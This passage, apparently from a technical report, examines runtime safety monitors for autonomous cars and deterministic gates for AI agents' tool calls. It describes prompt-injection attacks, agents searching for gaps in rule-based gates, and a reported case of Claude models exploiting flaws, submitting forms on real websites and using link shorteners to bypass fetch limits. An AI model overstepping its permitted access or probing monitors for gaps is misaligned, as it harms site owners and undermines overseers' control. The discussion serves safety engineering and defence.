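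These were demonstrations, so they give no failure rate. The rover's network steers by the same lidar distances that the monitor uses. The partitions protect the monitor from a crash or an attack on the network's side, but if the laser passes through a glass door, neither the network nor the monitor will detect the door.

### When perception misses the obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, and a stationary lorry is 80 metres ahead. The network that processes the camera images misclassifies the lorry's white side as sky and reports that the next vehicle is 200 metres away. The cage calculates a headway of ten seconds and lets the car accelerate. The car will hit the lorry, even though the cage's rule is sound and its arithmetic is correct. An extra margin of 50 metres wouldn't help, because the cage would still calculate 150 metres of clear road.

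The same problem affects newer designs in which large models that process images and language describe the scene, and monitors check that description against rules. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that perception errors inevitably carry over into the description. They recommend that perception software pass on its uncertainty and report "unknown" when it cannot interpret something. A monitor can then slow the car down, provided the software detects its own uncertainty.

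One remedy is to give the monitor a separate sensor. A radar may detect a lorry that the camera network missed, and a camera fault no longer disables the monitor. But nobody can prove that the two will never miss the same obstacle, and dirt or heavy snow may affect both. The developer has to estimate how often both will miss the same obstacle, and the rate of such common-cause failures is hard to estimate.

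Another remedy is to add a detector that estimates whether an image differs from those in the training data. Such detectors can flag doubtful results, but they offer no deterministic guarantee, and the network will also get some familiar-looking images wrong. Nesti and colleagues note that malicious changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence.

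False alarms also make these detectors less useful. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and 1 per cent of ordinary ones. It will raise about three correct alarms and 360 false ones an hour. Because most alarms are false, slowing down is a better response to one than braking hard.

### Obstacles that geometry can guarantee

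The third remedy is a detector simple enough to analyse. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design that applies Sha's architecture to perception. The learned software drives the car, while a separate safety layer with no learned components groups lidar points into obstacles by their geometry, without identifying what the obstacles are. If this layer finds an obstacle in the car's way that the learned software has missed, it stops the car.

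The safety layer is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the grouping method. Distant obstacles have to be taller because the laser beams spread out and fewer of them hit a small object.

The formula also limits the car's speed. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The safety layer will detect a one-metre-tall obstacle from 80 metres away and a half-metre one from 30 metres. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop within 80 metres from speeds up to 28 m/s, but within 30 metres only from speeds up to 16 m/s. The developer has to choose the smallest obstacle that the car must always stop for and limit its speed accordingly.

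This guarantee assumes that the lidar works and that the obstacle is stationary or moving away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or a car that crosses in front.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor | Nothing by itself, though one broken sensor need not disable the monitor | Obstacles hidden from both sensors |
| Detector of unfamiliar input | Nothing, though tests can measure how many errors it catches | Errors on images that look familiar |
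| Geometric detection | Detection of every obstacle above a calculated height, if the sensor works | Low obstacles. The guaranteed stop also excludes crossing traffic |

A car can combine all three, but only the geometric detector supports a proof.

### Letting the safety layer use learned information

Perception Simplex often stops the car needlessly because it cannot determine whether an obstacle is in the car's lane. The learned software can usually locate the lanes, but designers traditionally keep such information out of a safety layer because nobody can verify it. Bansal and colleagues prove that the layer can use some of it without losing the original guarantee.

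The safety layer may use a learned output if the component that produces it neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on that detector. Lane detection can meet this condition. The layer may not use anything that the obstacle detector relies on. Suppose both use the same pre-processed image, and a fault in the pre-processing has made the detector miss an obstacle. If a missed obstacle leads to an unsafe command with probability 0.8, and the same fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5, the car is in danger in 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, of such cases. If the safety layer does not use the shared image, the fault cannot mislead it, and the probability of danger falls to zero.

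The guarantee applies only when obstacle detection alone fails. If lane detection fails at the same time, Synergistic Simplex, which relies on it, makes the car less safe than Perception Simplex does. Suppose the lane fault leads to an unsafe command with probability 0.2, the missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9, and the lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. Bansal and colleagues' formulas then give a 92 per cent chance of danger with no safety layer, 20 per cent with Perception Simplex and 56 per cent with Synergistic Simplex.

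How much this matters depends on how often lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Bansal and colleagues treat lane detection as independent because it exchanges no information with the obstacle detector, but that does not make their failures statistically independent. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment exchanged no information either, and they still failed on the same difficult inputs. In the car, both outputs come from one network that processes the same camera and lidar data. If the outputs also share that network's early layers, the design comes close to the sharing that the proof rules out.

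Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in a simulator, ten times each. They made the learned software ignore an obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned software alone crashed every time, while both safety layers always stopped the car. With the obstacle in the next lane, where braking was unnecessary, the results differed:

| Design | Runs that finished the route | Average time when finished |
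|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Synergistic Simplex usually just released the accelerator when the obstacle was in the next lane. In a separate test, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to a planner that could change the car's route. The car then drove past the obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs. These tests used stationary obstacles and injected faults, so they show that the mechanism works but not how it would perform in real traffic.

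### Safe driving and failed missions

A delivery vehicle can avoid every obstacle and still fail at its task by skipping a stop, entering a restricted area or taking a detour that uses up its fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a monitor that predicts how each high-level command will affect both safety and the rest of the mission. If the monitor predicts that a command will break a safety or mission rule, a cautious fallback replaces it.

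In simulation, Tsai and Hariri injected mission faults into a planner and ran each design 108 times. Without a monitor, 44 per cent of missions succeeded. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults and left the success rate unchanged. A monitor that checked the mission rules, but only in the present state, detected problems in 41 per cent of runs, but often too late to save the mission, and the success rate was again 44 per cent. A predictive monitor raised the success rate to 73 per cent and cut the rate of restricted-area violations from 31 to 15 per cent.

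More than a quarter of the missions still failed. The planner in the main experiment followed fixed rules, so a learned planner might make errors unlike the injected faults. But the monitor added little computing time, less than a tenth of a millisecond per step. The monitor needs a written list of the mission's requirements, which is easier to produce for a delivery round than for a taxi ride whose passenger may change the destination.

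### What regulators ask for

No regulator discussed here accepts an envelope as a substitute for evidence about the learned component. EASA (2026) states in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It says developers should define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that their training data represent those conditions, test for robustness and monitor performance in service. In its view, the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much others rely on the system.

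That last principle leaves some room for cages. EASA suggests that AI tools may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies their outputs. This applies to tools that aviation organisations use in their work, not to software that flies an aircraft. A cage also checks much less than the whole output. It can establish that a steering command will not cause a collision, but not that it leads to the right runway. EASA's guidance separately includes "safety risk mitigation" for cases where developers cannot explain a learned component well enough, and a monitor with a backup would fit there.

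The European rules are not yet final. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply them to each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third edition of its technical guidance for comment, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for developers but gives no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them.

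A joint standard from SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE is meant to describe the development process in more detail. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) presented the process intended as the standard's core. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and the target for publication was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). According to EUROCAE, a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. A manufacturer whose network learned inside a shield may therefore have to agree with the regulator on much of the evidence case by case.

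Bansal and colleagues write that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, and DO-178C, the aviation software standard, both prohibit a safety layer from using learned information that nobody can verify. If so, using Synergistic Simplex would require regulators to accept its proof as grounds for an exception. The global rules that the United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 apply to the automated driving system as a whole, so a manufacturer has to show that the network and its cage are safe together.

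### What an envelope leaves to prove

For the hazards an envelope covers, the developer does not have to prove that every command from the network is safe or explain how the network produces its commands. The developer still has to show that the rule covers the important hazards, that the monitor receives correct measurements and that the backup can act in time. Needless interventions also have to be rare enough not to cause accidents themselves.

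A cage can greatly reduce the testing required. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car has fewer than one collision in 100 million hours. Without a cage, this would take about 300 million hours of testing without a collision. If a cage fails to catch only one of every 10,000 dangerous errors, the network can make one such error every 10,000 hours and still meet the target. About 30,000 hours without a dangerous error would then be enough, which a test fleet can achieve.

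But suppose the cage misses 1 per cent of the network's dangerous errors because the two share perception software. The network can then be allowed only about one dangerous error in a million hours, and the test grows to about 3 million hours. Giving the cage its own obstacle detector could shorten the test a hundredfold, if that removed the overlap between the cage's errors and the network's.

Retraining the network can change these figures even when the cage stays the same. If a new version drives more smoothly but makes dangerous errors ten times as often, the cage has to intervene ten times as often, and the risk of a dangerous error getting past it also rises tenfold. The developer can keep the proof of the cage but has to measure the new network's error rate.

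## Can deterministic limits bound software agents?

A car's safety cage can check a braking command against a distance in metres. An AI agent that works with software instead issues commands to delete a file, send an email or buy storage. Its primary controller is a language model, which nobody can fully verify. The model reads a request, plans the steps and carries them out by calling tools, the programs it has permission to operate. Developers can still put a small program between the model and its tools to apply fixed rules to every call.

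### A gate in front of the tools

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Progent* that tool calls are a good place for a check because the agent acts on the outside world only through them. Each call has a fixed form, a tool name and a list of arguments, so a simple rule can test whether the recipient of an email is on an approved list. No simple rule can interpret the model's reasoning, which is free text. As in a Simplex system, the check works the same way however the model reached its decision.

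*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers four responses when the gate rejects a call: stop the task, ask the user, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider. The last guarantees nothing, because it returns the decision to the model that made the mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule allows payments to verified relatives and requires the user to confirm all others. If the agent tries to pay a colleague who is also called Bob, the rule will catch the error, provided the list of relatives is correct.

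### An agent that maintains a database

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, describe an agent that has to keep a database's disks less than 80 per cent full. It finds a backup volume at 95 per cent and looks for something to delete. It misunderstands the label on a folder marked "active" and decides to empty it, but the folder holds the only backups that could restore the database. The agent has permission to delete files there, and the command is correctly written, so ordinary access controls allow it.

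Fixed limits around such an agent might look like this:

| Limit | Rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | The agent may read measurements, add storage, tidy tables and delete files over 30 days old from one named folder | Harm done with permitted actions |
| Spending cap | Purchases may not exceed $200 a day in total | Useless purchases below the cap |
| Reversible transactions | The database undoes any change that would delete more than 1,000 rows | Smaller wrong changes, and effects outside the database |
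| Protected copy | Another system makes a copy every hour and keeps it for 30 days, and the agent cannot alter it | Leaked data, and damage that nobody notices for 30 days |

This allow-list would stop the agent from emptying the "active" folder. If the list permitted deletion anywhere on the volume, only the protected copy would save the data. The copy is the strongest of these limits because it works even if nobody foresaw the mistake. It is stored in a separate account whose password the agent does not have, so a bug in the gate does not expose it. The states from which the copy can restore the database correspond to the recoverable region of a Simplex system. Staff still have to practise restoring from the copy, because an unreadable backup is a latent failure.

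The spending cap has to apply to the agent's total spending. A limit of $50 per purchase would let the agent spend $5,000 in a hundred purchases, much as the original MCAS limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total movement. The gate also has to set the money aside before it approves a purchase. If $60 is left and two requests for $50 arrive together, a gate that checks both before recording either will approve both and overspend by $40.

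A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes all together or not at all. If a command meant to remove 200 duplicate rows would remove 40,000, the database can cancel the whole group. But the database can't recall an email or a customer list that the agent has already sent.

Refusing a command is not always safe either. If the disk is 95 per cent full and fills by one percentage point an hour, a gate that rejects every clean-up will let the database run out of space in five hours. The system therefore needs a backup controller that does more than refuse commands, such as a short script that buys more storage within the cap, and must alert a person while there is still time to act.

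### Tests of rule-based gates

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that controls a simulated household robot. The robot carried out between 0 and 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions without rules, depending on the hazard, and none with them. One rule protected a laptop by allowing the robot to pour water only onto a short list of suitable objects, such as houseplants. With the rules, the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

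In a second test, on an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged about 91 per cent of the programs. This figure excludes two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault that the instructions asked for. The gate then referred flagged programs to a person, and about one in six flagged programs was harmless.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that a gate can enforce a rule reliably, but not that people will think of the right rules in advance. A further experiment came closer to testing that by having OpenAI's o1 model write rules after seeing a tenth of the dangerous examples. Its rules for the robot caught 71 per cent of the hazards.

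Progent addresses a different danger, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list with instructions to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The rules for this task allow the agent to read emails and to post only to that account. No rule allows it to send email, so the gate blocks the attempt.

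The right rules depend on the task, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. To keep an attacker from loosening them, a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each new set with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

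Every call the new rules allow was therefore already allowed. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions cannot grow unnoticed. In tests, 6 per cent of the revisions needed approval.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second collection, ASB. The agents still completed about as many tasks as before. However, the AgentDojo figure comes from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee had no effect and the result depended on how well the drafting model chose its rules. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

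*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on complete and correct rules, and that malicious text may lead an update to relax them. The solver answers the second objection only if someone is prepared to refuse updates that expand the agent's permissions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the gate does not cover what the agent writes to its user. It would not stop an agent that has been tricked into giving bad financial advice, because giving the advice involves no forbidden call.

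CaMeL, a 2025 design, splits the agent's work between two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The second reads the emails and web pages but has no tools, and can only return values such as a date or an address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how an interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before every tool call. An attacker can therefore change a value but not the plan. If the user asks the agent to send a report to an address given in an email, an attacker might substitute another address, but the interpreter will block the message unless the report's label permits that reader. A false meeting date might still get through, because it doesn't violate any rule about who may read the data.

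According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) mentions a comparatively modest loss of usefulness and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

### What a second model can judge

Fixed rules did badly when He and Yu tested them on changes to cloud systems, where the danger often depends on context. An agent that tries to fix a connection fault by opening a database to the entire internet may have every right to change firewall settings. The rules checked the form of each request but not the agent's reasons for making it. He and Yu compared them with language models that reviewed both:

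| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel made up of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models with different roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Semantic Quorum Assurance, the last of these designs, uses two to seven reviewers, depending on the risk, and gives them roles such as security auditor or database administrator. Some reviewers can veto a change. The median review took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds.

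The panel whose members all used the same model did no better than a single reviewer, which suggests that its members made the same mistakes. The comparison is not quite fair, because the panel used a small, fast model and the single reviewer may have used a stronger one. The reviewers' roles also mattered. When they all had the same generic instructions, the panel approved 14.8 per cent of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1 per cent of safe ones.

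The 0.3 per cent corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials, five for each of 120 unsafe changes. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates and decided themselves which were unsafe, so real operations may produce more surprises. They also calculated that the panel would approve 8.4 per cent of unsafe changes if the reviewers' failures were fully correlated.

He and Yu prove that no change can get through the gate without signed votes on exactly that change from the correct panel, provided that nobody has compromised the gate and that every change has to pass through it. They only estimate how often the votes are wrong. A deterministic gate can thus enforce a judgement reliably without improving it.

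If a rule can describe the danger exactly, as with a spending limit, a second model adds cost and a chance of error. A diverse panel may catch most mistakes when no rule can do that, as with the firewall, but an error rate of 0.3 per cent would still be too high for actions that nobody can undo. At that rate, an agent that proposed ten unsafe deletions a day would get one past the panel about once a month, so the protected copy would still be necessary.

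### Why software is harder to fence in than a car

A car approaches a wall gradually, so a monitor can measure the remaining distance, but a database agent can be one command away from disaster at any moment. Leaving the last folder name out of a deletion command changes only a few characters, but may destroy every backup instead of one. There is usually no margin that shrinks as the danger approaches, and a gate can't soften a deletion the way a filter reduces an acceleration. The exceptions are quantities that a program can count, such as money, rows or messages per hour. The remaining budget is then a margin, and a gate could slow an agent's spending as the budget ran out.

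The car's boundary also comes from physics. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's system for engineering and space operations in which learned models propose actions, fixed limits can veto them, and validated physical calculations make the final decision. The paper argues that a second language model is a poor substitute for those calculations because it often has the same blind spots as the first. A software team has no equation for the effect of deleting a file, because that effect depends on the other programs and people that use the file. The team can try the deletion on a copy of the system first, but this reveals only the problems that its tests look for.

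"Too close" is also easier to define than "harmful", and a rule can easily miss its purpose. In one of He and Yu's examples, a request to delete old backup files includes a condition meant to ensure that backups still exist afterwards. The condition counts backup volumes, the storage areas that hold the files, so an agent could delete every file on the last volume and the count would still be one. A better rule would require a recent copy that has passed a trial restore, but somebody has to think of it. Zheng and colleagues, who propose similar checks for physical machines, list writing specifications among the field's open research problems.

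An agent trying to finish its task might look for a way around the monitor, which a worn part cannot do. Suppose one in 500 ways of carrying out a forbidden action gets past the rules. A random fault that produced one such action would have a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding. An agent that tried 100 different ways would have an 18 per cent chance, and one that tried 1,000 would have an 86 per cent chance. An agent that learned from each refusal would do better. Progent's gate returns its reason for blocking a call so that the agent can adjust its plan. This helps an honest agent finish its work, but it also gives useful information to an agent looking for a gap.

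One defence is to latch the gate, as some Simplex systems do. If the gate suspended the task after five refusals, the agent's chance would fall to 1 per cent. But a badly written rule would then stop many legitimate tasks.

### Claude on real websites

Software agents have got around limits in practice. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. In other cases, Claude reached data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact, and considered them much less severe than security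 incidents it had reported in July and September.

The link-shortening cases show how an agent can get around a rule without breaking into anything. Anthropic gives few details, but if a rule checks only the address that the model submits, a short link can pass the check and then redirect to a page the rule would have blocked. The rule would fail its purpose despite being deterministic. Checking the final address as well would close that gap, but others might remain.

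Anthropic set a harder limit by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). A model without a connection cannot reach a real website whatever address it tries, so nobody has to predict how it might get around a restriction. The drawback is that tests on imitation websites may not show how a model behaves on real ones. The limit also covers only evaluations, but the report describes actions during ordinary internal use too.

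Even a hard limit has to be set up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of test records for cases in which models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. In evaluations run inside its sandbox tools, the company found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside systems. It did find misconfigured sandboxes, and models had made use of the wrong settings, though without compromising anything outside.

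Anthropic has also added a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories. If it detects that a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly gained internet access, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can make mistakes, so it does not guarantee containment, but it can detect a badly configured sandbox, which the sandbox itself cannot do. The two layers also differ more from each other than two classifiers would.

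### Do safeguards on AI fail together?

Developers also try to train models not to pursue harmful goals, and they combine several techniques in case one fails. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the benefit of combining techniques depends heavily on how independent their failures are. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed in the same circumstances.

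Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. One technique rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and another uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles instead. A third uses debates between AI systems, and a fourth adjusts a model's internal signals. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the techniques can fail in the same ways, though they also differ notably.

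Their analysis is theoretical, and they describe the question as inherently uncertain because it concerns how techniques would perform in circumstances that have not yet arisen. They do cite one 2024 experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and three standard training methods together failed to remove it.

A less reliable safeguard can be the better addition if its failures overlap less with those of the existing one. Suppose the first safeguard fails in 10 per cent of cases. If a second fails in only 5 per cent, but always when the first does too, 5 per cent of cases remain unprotected. If the second instead fails in 20 per cent of cases, independently of the first, only 2 per cent remain unprotected. Dung and Mai therefore want research to favour techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if they fail more often.

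A gate outside the model looks like a good candidate for an independent second layer. Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of their comparison, but they call such methods promising because they differ so much from the techniques they studied. The Progent tests give a rough indication of how independent a gate is. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the agent, 39.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without the gate and 1.0 per cent with it, so the gate let through about one in 40 of the attacks that got past the model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted more attacks on its own, the figures were 6.8 and 0.5 per cent, or about one in 14. The gate still stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that got past Claude Sonnet 4, but those attacks were about three times as likely to get through the gate as the ones that got past GPT-4o. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts this pattern when some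 cases are difficult for both layers, although such low percentages may rest on only a few attacks.

Part of the overlap may arise because Progent uses a language model to draft its rules, and a cleverly worded attack could mislead both that model and the agent. A fixed spending cap avoids this weakness, but it shares one of the conditions on Dung and Mai's list, because a developer who finds safety too expensive can raise the cap or remove the gate.

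### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that developers of powerful AI systems should aim for a quantitative safety guarantee. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance of safety.

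The car approaching the wall already has all three parts: the braking equation is its world model, the rule against touching the wall is its specification, and the proof is by induction. The database agent could have a small version, with a model of the tables and backups and a rule that a restorable copy must always exist. For an agent that negotiates contracts or gives medical advice, the world model would have to predict what people do, and the specification would have to define harm to them, which is much harder than defining whether a backup exists.

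Critics doubt that the method can extend that far. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world, because models of the world are approximate and nobody can measure the world's starting state completely. Dung and Mai add that a system with a valid proof can still cause a catastrophe if the proof defines safety too narrowly. They also warn that a provably safe system might perform too poorly for anyone to use it. Better tools for writing proofs would help with the verifier, but these objections concern the world model, the definition of safety and the system's performance.

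Supporters can reply that an approximate model still allows useful guarantees if it includes its own uncertainty, as the calculations for cars and aircraft do. This is convincing where measurements can bound the uncertainty, but less so for human behaviour, where nobody knows how large the error might be.

The proposal has since led to research on narrower applications. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as its first director and an initial budget of £59 million. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal, has put forward a related design called Scientist AI. As Dung and Mai describe it, this system would have no goals of its own. It would form theories about the world and answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating whether a proposed action would cause harm.

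Such a guardrail could judge cases that no list of rules covers, like the firewall change. But it would be a learned model, so developers would have to establish how often its estimates are wrong and whether it misjudges the same actions as the agent it supervises.
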